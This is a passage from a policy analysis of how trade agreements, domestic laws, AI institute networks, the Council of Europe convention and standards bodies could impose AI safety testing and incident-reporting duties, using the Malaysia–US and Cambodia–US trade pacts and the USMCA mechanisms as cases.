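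Malaysia and Cambodia signed their trade agreements with the United States on 26 October 2025. The World Trade Institute's copies, *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and *Cambodia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), have closely matching digital sections. Both countries promise not to discriminate through digital services taxes, to allow data transfers "across trusted borders", and not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Nearly all the digital obligations bind only Malaysia and Cambodia, although the United States also accepts the ban on customs duties in its agreement with Malaysia.

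The source-code rule, Article 3.4 in both agreements, is much broader than USMCA's. Neither country may require an American company to hand over or give access to "a particular technology", a production process, its source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. This wording causes problems for two of the test measures that fared better under USMCA.

| Measure applied by Malaysia to an American developer | Likely result | Main reason |
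|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Open to dispute | Query access to an unreleased model could be access to "a particular technology" |
| Published safety framework | Passes | The developer may withhold trade secrets |
| Incident reporting | Passes | A report describes an event and need not hand over technology |
| Access to weights | Probably fails | Weights are a technology, even if they are not source code |
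| Inspection of source code | Fails | The exception covers specific investigations, not routine inspections |

Malaysia would have the better argument on query access, because paying customers already get the same kind of access. But customers cannot buy access to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, so a developer's complaint would at least sound plausible in Washington.

After an accident, Malaysia and Cambodia may both require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation. The exception does not mention other technology, so a Malaysian regulator could get the code that runs a model but might not get the weights, even though the weights would be more informative. Malaysia has a separate exception for software used in critical infrastructure, which might cover a model that helps run a power grid. Cambodia has only the exception for investigations.

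Article 2.2 of the Malaysian agreement also requires Malaysia to admit American goods that comply with applicable American or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". If a household robot met an American safety standard, Malaysia could hardly hold it back for 30 days of its own tests. Malaysia's best reply would be that no American standard deals with biological weapons, so none is "applicable" to that danger. Cambodia made nearly the same promise. Both promises cover only goods, so they don't affect a hosted model.

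Malaysia's agreement also incorporates any services commitment that Malaysia makes to another country in a trade agreement, except within ASEAN. If Malaysia promised the EU to accept European safety reports on hosted models, the United States could claim the same treatment for American reports.

The agreements nevertheless contain some of the best evidence that a trade treaty can export a regulatory duty. Article 2.9 requires Malaysia to ban imports made with forced labour within two years of the agreement's entry into force. A sponsor of AI safety would want the same kind of commitment from a partner, a new law with a deadline. Washington has backed the demand with tariffs, and *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that Malaysia's lower rate depends on the labour reforms it has promised. The United States could use the same pressure to get its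 partners to require AI testing.

### Malaysia's duty to consult the United States

Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to "consult with the United States" before it enters a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Cambodia accepted the same article. An EU–Malaysia agreement that required testing of frontier models could trigger this requirement, since most of the affected developers would be American.

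Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said on the day of the signing that Malaysia would not need American approval: "it is not mandatory. It is just consultation" (Malay Mail's *‘Not mandatory, just consultation’* (2025)). Critics in Malaysia think the agreement's article effectively gives Washington a veto and compromises the country's freedom to choose its partners.

The minister is right that the article doesn't require consent, but it says Malaysia "shall" consult, so he is wrong if he meant that Malaysia could skip the consultation. The critics have a point about the consequences, because under Article 5.3 the United States may end the deal and restore its 2025 tariff rate if Malaysia concludes a free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential American interests and consultations fail. A digital agreement that opened no markets might not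 count as "preferential", but the United States could still end the deal, since either side can do so for any reason on 180 days' notice.

Article 3.3 also doesn't specify who decides whether an agreement jeopardises American interests. The sample testing clause would lower the risk because it accepts reports from American evaluators too, which would make it harder for the United States to describe it as an attack on its companies.

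### Signed agreements and tariff promises

CCIA reports that after signing, both sides must complete their domestic procedures and notify each other before any of these agreements takes effect. Cambodia's takes effect with the last notification, Malaysia's 60 days after the notifications are exchanged, and Indonesia's after 90 days. CCIA calls all ten agreements binding, but its mapping does not establish which partners have met these conditions.

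Malaysia had not met them by the summer. Its agreement was still unratified in June (The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026)). In July the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to involve members of parliament before any decision on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). For Cambodia, USTR's signing announcement, *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes a "legally binding agreement", but that description does not establish whether the agreement has taken effect.

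The tariff promises have been less secure than the partners expected. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court invalidated the framework behind the reciprocal tariffs, according to the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers unfair, even when they breach no treaty. From 24 July, it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, including 10% on Malaysia, as reported in Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026).

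In November Washington proposed further tariffs over excess industrial capacity. Malaysia faces up to 18%, or up to 25% if Washington is dissatisfied with the consultations and with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Johari told parliament that the total could reach 28%, although Washington had promised not to exceed 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). Only the 10% tariff is in effect so far, and Washington will set the final rates in early 2027. Cambodia also faces a proposed 18% tariff despite its agreement (Kiripost, *US Pledges to Strengthen Ties with Cambodia Amid Imposing New 18% Tariff*).

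Malaysia would have little legal remedy. Article 7.4 preserves each side's freedom to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices and provides no dispute panel. A government that suspects a breach consults the other side "when practicable" and then acts under its own law. Both countries have that right, but Malaysia depends far more on the American market than the United States does on Malaysia's. Bangladesh's agreement is openly one-sided. CCIA notes that it expressly lets the United States restore its tariffs if talks over a breach fail.

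Other governments are still seeking deals. Thailand confirmed the terms of one on 17 November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement* with Thailand on reciprocal trade (2026). The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reports that the deal may take several months to come into effect and that Thailand hopes to bring its proposed new tariff below 18%. A government still negotiating its tariff rate has a strong reason to avoid any new clause that might annoy Washington.

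### How Canada dropped its digital services tax

A government can give up a measure without any tribunal ruling against it, as Canada did with its tax on large technology companies. The tax, enacted in 2024 and retroactive to 2022, was set at 3% of their revenue from Canadian users. It applied to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million. Most of the money would have come from American companies.

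The Biden administration requested consultations with Canada under USMCA in August 2024, arguing that Canada's digital services tax discriminated against US companies. Consultations are the first step towards a dispute panel, but the case never reached one. The first tax payments were due on 30 June 2025. Three days earlier, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax and threatened new tariffs. On 29 June Canada announced that it would cancel the tax, and the talks resumed.

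Canada might have won before a panel, because its thresholds didn't mention nationality and it could have argued that they tracked the size of a business. But a ruling would have taken many months, and most of Canada's exports go to the United States. A legal right is much less useful to a government that can't withstand retaliation while it waits for a ruling.

The concession didn't bring a lasting settlement either. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by USMCA from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

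Canada would not necessarily have to drop an AI safety law as it dropped the digital services tax. The Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, almost all of it a direct loss to the companies. A 30-day test costs a developer far less, so the White House would have less reason to fight it. Governments also differ in how much they concede. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it made its own deal with Washington in May 2025. Still, Canada would be wise to find out how the American government and the main developers would react before it passed a testing law. It would also be wise to act at the same time as other countries if it could, because Washington can punish one small partner more easily than twenty.

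### What a panel can do

Suppose two governments agree on the testing clause and one never passes the law needed to carry it out. Most trade agreements offer a dispute procedure like USMCA's. The complaining government asks for consultations and, if they fail, may request a panel after 75 days. The two sides choose five panellists, who hear written and oral arguments and issue a first report within 150 days of the last appointment. The final report should follow 30 days later. The process takes about eight and a half months, plus the time needed to choose the panel.

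Actual cases take longer. The United States requested a panel on Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn in August 2023 and won 16 months later, in December 2024. The American labour case against Guatemala took almost seven years from the request for consultations to the ruling. Either delay is longer than the commercial life of many frontier models. A panel is therefore better suited to challenging a missing law than a single skipped test.

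Winning a trade dispute doesn't guarantee that the losing country will comply. Mexico repealed its corn restrictions within two months of losing. But when Mexico and Canada won a USMCA case over American rules for cars, in a ruling published in January 2023, the United States did not change its method. Two years later, neither winner had retaliated.

Retaliation means that the winner of a dispute suspends benefits it owed the loser, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If Singapore failed to require safety tests, for example, the EU might put tariffs on Singaporean chemicals. Chemical exporters would suffer for the failures of a regulator and an AI developer, and the EU would hope that the exporters lobbied their government.

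A more basic difficulty with enforcing a safety clause is that panels normally limit retaliation to the value of the trade benefits the winner has lost. If Singapore doesn't test models, European developers can sell there more easily, so the EU may have lost no trade and could have no right to retaliate. Even in an ordinary market-access case, the amount allowed can be far less than the winner claims. After winning the online gambling dispute, Antigua claimed $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed it $21 million.

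The drafters of an AI clause should therefore write the remedy into the treaty. The 2004 agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic is one model. In labour cases, a panel could order a government to pay up to $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a fund for improving labour enforcement in its own territory. Under an AI clause, the money could pay for evaluators. This would suit partners that had failed to enforce the clause because they lacked staff, but a rich government determined to protect its developers might pay rather than comply.

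### Blocked appeals at the WTO

A government could also bring a WTO case, for example if a partner's testing law exempted domestic developers. But since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling then has no legal effect and the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

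The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body in January 2023 after panels rejected its security defence of the steel and aluminium tariffs. The Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals, so the panels' rulings never became binding. Canada could do the same if Washington won a WTO case against a Canadian AI law. That would protect the law from a binding ruling, but not from the kind of tariff threat that ended Canada's digital services tax.

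More than 50 WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Singapore, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined. Two members of this group can therefore still get a final WTO ruling on AI rules for robots or services, but a case involving the United States may never reach one.

Digital trade agreements generally allow no appeal, so their panels don't depend on the WTO's Appellate Body. This is a good reason to put an AI duty in the text of such an agreement. A government that loses can still refuse to comply, but it can't block the ruling by appealing.

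### A complaint against a single factory

USMCA also has a rapid-response labour mechanism that avoids some of these problems. It lets the United States or Canada act against a single workplace in Mexico that denies workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. The consequences fall on the company's exports rather than on Mexico's as a whole.

A union or worker can petition the US government, which has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The United States then asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to agree and 45 days to investigate. If it finds a violation, the two governments negotiate a plan to correct it. If they disagree, three panellists can decide the case and may visit the site. In the meantime, the United States can delay the final customs settlement on the factory's goods, which leaves the importer unsure what it will owe. A factory with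 a confirmed violation can lose its tariff preference, and repeat offenders can lose access to the American market.

The first case concerned a General Motors truck plant in Silao, where officials had found irregularities in a vote on the union contract. The United States asked for a review on 12 May 2021, and the governments announced a plan 57 days later. In August the workers rejected the old contract in a new vote with outside observers. They elected an independent union the following February and won an 8.5% pay rise in May.

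By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times, while USMCA's ordinary procedure had produced only five panel reports over roughly the same period. Most cases ended in an agreed solution without a panel, and the results included new union elections, back pay and the return of dismissed workers. The record doesn't prove that Mexican labour conditions improved overall, because a successful case changes one workplace. The mechanism also has legal limits. In 2024, the first panel to issue a decision held that it had no jurisdiction over a long-running dispute at the San Martín mine.

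### Could it work against a single developer?

An AI version could follow the same steps. Suppose the EU learns that a Singaporean developer released a covered model after ten days of testing instead of the required 30. The EU asks Singapore for a review, which Singapore must finish within 45 days. If the developer broke the rule, it has to complete the test. If it refuses, the EU stops accepting Singaporean test reports on that developer's models but still accepts them for other companies in Singapore. The developer must then pay for a second test before each European release.

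Withdrawing recognition of a partner's tests is the natural penalty, because tariffs do not apply to hosted models and so there is no tariff preference to withdraw. But it works only if the partners already recognise each other's tests, and only against developers that want to sell in both markets.

The procedure would also be hard to apply to the companies that matter most. The Silao plant was in Mexico, where Mexican inspectors could enter it and Mexican courts could order changes. If the developer were in California, Singaporean investigators could examine what it did in Singapore but could not make it open its offices or computers. That would require the United States to join the mechanism, and it drafted the labour version to protect itself by allowing a complaint against an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an order from the US labour board.

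Evidence would also be scarcer than at a car plant, where thousands of workers can see whether someone has stuffed a ballot box. Only a few employees may know that a developer shortened a safety test, and they may risk their careers by reporting it. California's SB 53 protects some of them as whistleblowers. An AI mechanism would need similar protection in every member country and a confidential way to file a complaint.

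The labour mechanism had unusually favourable conditions. Mexico had passed a major labour reform in 2019, so the complaints often supported what its government already wanted to do. The United States buys about four-fifths of Mexico's exports, and Congress set aside $180 million to help implement the reform. A sponsor of AI safety obligations would need to offer something comparable, such as training for evaluators, access to computers for testing and a few years to prepare. The reciprocal trade agreements already include such grace periods. Cambodia's agreement gives it five years to digitise its customs procedures because it is one of the world's least developed countries.

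Mexican workers could vote again after a flawed ballot, but a developer can't take back published weights, so for open-weight models the procedure would have to begin before release. It would also have to include a power to order a short delay while the two governments check whether the developer has completed its tests.

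## Choosing between a trade agreement and other instruments

A safety clause in a trade agreement would bind only the governments that sign it, and neither the United States nor China is likely to sign one for now. A government that wants safer models has other options. If its market is large, developers may follow its law everywhere. Its AI institute can develop tests with other governments' institutes. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. Technical bodies write standards that laws and contracts can refer to.

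| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it can change | What follows a breach | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement | Governments that join | Slowly, unless a committee can amend an annex | Consultations, then perhaps a panel and retaliation | Trade ministries; parliaments often just vote yes or no |
| Domestic law of a large market | Every developer that sells there | Years for a new law, months for guidance | Fines or a sales ban | That country's legislature |
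| Network of AI institutes | Nobody | As soon as its members agree | Some loss of trust | Institutes from ten members |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify it | Slowly, because every party must accept an amendment | Negotiation | Council members and other governments that took part |
| Standards bodies | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to the standard | Often years | Perhaps the loss of a certificate | Technical experts, many of them from companies |

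### Domestic law with effects abroad

Of the four alternatives, domestic law is the furthest along, since SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply.

Such laws can change what companies do in countries that never adopted them. *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade* (Borchert and Winters, 2021) gives the example of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. About 500 million people had to accept new terms for their data, and companies changed their policies worldwide, which affected a further four billion.

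Companies often apply one jurisdiction's rules in every market to avoid running two versions of a product, and a published safety framework can be read abroad in any case. Incident reports don't spread in the same way, because a developer that has reported a break-in to the AI Office in Brussels has no legal reason to send a copy to the Canadian government.

Smaller markets can't count on this effect for their own laws. Borchert and Winters also warn that a medium-sized economy may sign a treaty that doesn't suit it if it hasn't decided what rules it wants at home, but will find it hard to agree with anyone if it has fixed every detail in advance. For AI safety, that favours passing a domestic law first and leaving room in it for a partner's tests.

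### Cooperation among AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

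That was 20 months after the Network's founding, so informal cooperation isn't always quick. The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is also narrow. It covers computer-graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model tends to behave. A regulator would need several of these to find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The Network plans to turn to agents next.

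Cooperation of this kind also depends on politics. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

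The episode ended well for the British institute, but a single request from Washington had put its access in doubt. A British law against selling untested models would have given the companies a commercial reason to resist the request. A trade clause between Britain and Canada would have helped only if it had led to such a law.

Two days after that report, Britain and Canada renewed their own arrangement, which did not require a treaty. They will share information on frontier risks, work together on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

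### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closer to the testing measure than any published trade provision. Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems. Those measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before an AI system's first use and after significant changes. They must also include monitoring and documentation of risks.

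Other articles limit much of this. The convention covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That includes the risk from a model that could kill thousands of people, because it threatens the right to life, but a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

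Each government declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what developers in Europe already have to do.

Enforcement is weak. Parties report on their progress within two years and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and no party can take another to a panel unless the other agrees.

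The convention isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. Because the EU isn't a member state, four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states.

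A government can use both the convention and a trade clause. Article 27 lets parties that have their own agreement on the same matters apply that agreement, as long as this is consistent with the convention's purpose. Canada and the EU could therefore ratify the convention and still make firmer commitments to each other in a trade agreement.

### Technical standards

None of the AI standards published so far could replace a test for dangerous abilities, and the European standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in January 2026. The institutes' guidance on testing frontier models is a start, but it is advice to evaluators and sets no pass mark.

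Accounting shows how widely a standard can spread once governments adopt it. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, has no power over any company, but 144 of the 166 jurisdictions that its parent foundation analysed require its standards for all or most listed companies and financial institutions. National law makes the standards binding, and the board can revise them without a treaty.

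### The case for trade agreements

Kushe and Mugdha argue in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (2025) that trade agreements are the only workable way to align countries' AI rules for now. A single member can block progress at the WTO, the OECD and UNESCO principles are not binding, and the EU, China and the United States disagree too much for a global treaty. A trade agreement could set up a standing committee on AI, let it update technical annexes, and require the parties to notify each other of safety incidents.

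Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, economists at the UN commission for Asia and the Pacific, make a milder version of the argument in *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*. They write that the WTO is the logical forum, but its slowness has led governments to see trade agreements as a more immediate solution.

Existing agreements save negotiators less work than they seem to. Negotiators can reuse the committees, meetings and dispute panels, but the AI safety obligation would be new, and the parties would have to accept it as they would any other amendment. The existing AI articles offer little to build on. Sutthivana and colleagues found that six of the nine agreements with dedicated AI provisions in the region they studied don't specify which governance frameworks the parties should use.

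Trade agreements are also binding, which is an advantage over the institutes' network, and most have a stronger dispute procedure than the convention. But Kushe and Mugdha concede that the AI provisions in the 18 agreements they count are largely aspirational. They propose giving each "shall endeavour" clause a deadline, after which it would become a firm commitment. This might win over governments that need time to pass a law, but it might also attract governments that expect to leave office before the deadline.

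Kushe and Mugdha's December 2025 claim that wider forums have stalled is less fair now, because 66 WTO members have since adopted interim arrangements for their e-commerce agreement and the EU has ratified the convention. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies' priorities for governing AI were converging. But none of these developments creates a duty for frontier developers to test their models.

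Two newer channels matter because they include China. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026)). Its stated aims include safe development, but China Daily's report mentions no duty on developers. In September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). A warning about an American or Chinese model may reach the other government faster through this channel than through any trade agreement now in prospect, though third countries would still need their own arrangements.

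Trade agreements also leave gaps in membership. Sutthivana and colleagues note that the least developed countries are generally absent from agreements with AI provisions, apart from Cambodia, which has one with the United Arab Emirates. Many developing countries also lack the expertise to negotiate such rules, so a standard clause would mostly reflect what richer governments want.

### Secrecy, commerce and slow amendment

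EDRi, the network of digital rights groups, thinks that trade agreements may be the wrong place for rules on AI. Its paper *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025) objects that governments negotiate these agreements behind closed doors, that large technology firms influence the result, and that the agreements are "notoriously difficult to revise once signed".

The complaint about secrecy is sound. EDRi could read the Singapore agreement before ratification, but only after the negotiators had settled the text, whereas the AI Act went through years of public amendments. But governments could choose to negotiate trade agreements more openly. Domínguez de Olazábal suggests that the Commission check every digital trade agreement against EU law, with its digital and justice departments taking part, and publish the result before concluding the deal. This would work well for a safety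 clause because officials who know AI law would see the draft in time to correct it.

Exporters gain commercially from mutual recognition but not from a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market. A trade negotiation is therefore more likely to make tests cheaper than to make them stricter.

Slow amendment is a bigger problem for clauses that ban government measures than for clauses that set minimum duties. A source-code clause that turns out to be too broad can block a law that the public needs. A clause requiring 30 days of testing may turn out to be too weak to achieve much, but each government can still require 60, subject to its other trade commitments. Annexes that a committee can amend reduce the problem further.

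EDRi's worry applies more to the agreement as a whole. A partner may accept the safety clause only in return for a strict source-code clause or a firmer rule on data flows. Canada could then be promised incident reports but lose the power to inspect the software that caused the incidents. A government that can't get the safety clause without such a concession would do better to look for another instrument.

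### What finance does instead

Patrick Leblond, of the University of Ottawa, makes a different objection in a chapter on data flows in Borchert and Winters' book, and it also applies to AI safety obligations. Trade agreements allow exceptions for "legitimate" and "necessary" measures, but there are no agreed international standards for judging data rules, so a few panellists would have to decide what a country may do to protect its citizens. Governments may avoid bringing disputes for fear of the precedent, which would leave the agreement's rules with little effect.

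Leblond would leave such questions to a new body modelled on those that set financial standards. The Basel Committee, created in 1974, brings together central bankers and bank supervisors. Its decisions have no legal force, but members follow them because they want to stay on the committee and because markets distrust banks from countries that don't.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) shows how such a club can change national laws. In 2002 it adopted a memorandum on sharing information for enforcement. A regulator could join only after a screening showed that its country's law allowed it to share what others might request. In 2010 IOSCO decided to put members that hadn't applied by 2013 on a watch list, and it later offered them technical help. Members that still hadn't joined eventually lost their votes and committee seats. Countries amended their laws to join,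 so IOSCO exported a regulatory duty without a trade agreement.

The comparison with AI has limits. IOSCO's members are mostly regulators with legal powers, while an institute like AISI relies on companies' goodwill and would have little to offer if they stopped cooperating. A bank from a distrusted country pays more to borrow, but customers have shown no sign of avoiding AI models from countries with weak regulators. Leblond acknowledges that critics see bodies like IOSCO as exclusive clubs that export rich countries' rules, so moving AI out of trade talks would not by itself make the process more open.

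Agreed standards would not always settle a trade dispute either. In the WTO case on Argentina's financial rules, the panel declined to judge Argentina's reasons by international standards, because the services agreement doesn't refer to any. The Canada-EU trade agreement deals with this by naming internationally agreed financial standards as a benchmark for certain measures. An AI clause could likewise require panels to use a standard written by specialists.

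### Which instrument for which duty

The domestic law of a large market is the best instrument for requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks. People in other countries can use a published framework regardless of which government required it, so a trade clause adds little. A clause would matter mainly if the country with the law later wanted to repeal it, because a trade partner could then object, or if a partner wanted its own authority to punish developers that break the promises in their frameworks.

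Pre-release testing needs a domestic law to make developers cooperate and institutes to develop the tests. A trade clause is worth adding once evaluators in two countries have tested the same models and trust each other's results. Until then, a memorandum like the one between Britain and Canada is enough. After that, a clause can spare developers a second test, protect the law from challenge by the trade partner, and guarantee regulators access to details that evaluators don't publish. Canada's institute recommends not publishing material such as questions about biological weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards, and a regulator asked to accept a foreign report may need to see that material.

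A trade clause adds most to incident reporting. Domestic law can make a developer report incidents to its regulator, but it can't oblige a foreign government to share the reports it receives. The institutes' network creates no such duty, and under the convention parties exchange information only "as appropriate". The sample clause on incident reporting would fill this gap. Governments with no trade agreement under negotiation could start with a memorandum modelled on IOSCO's, open only to countries whose laws let them share the reports.
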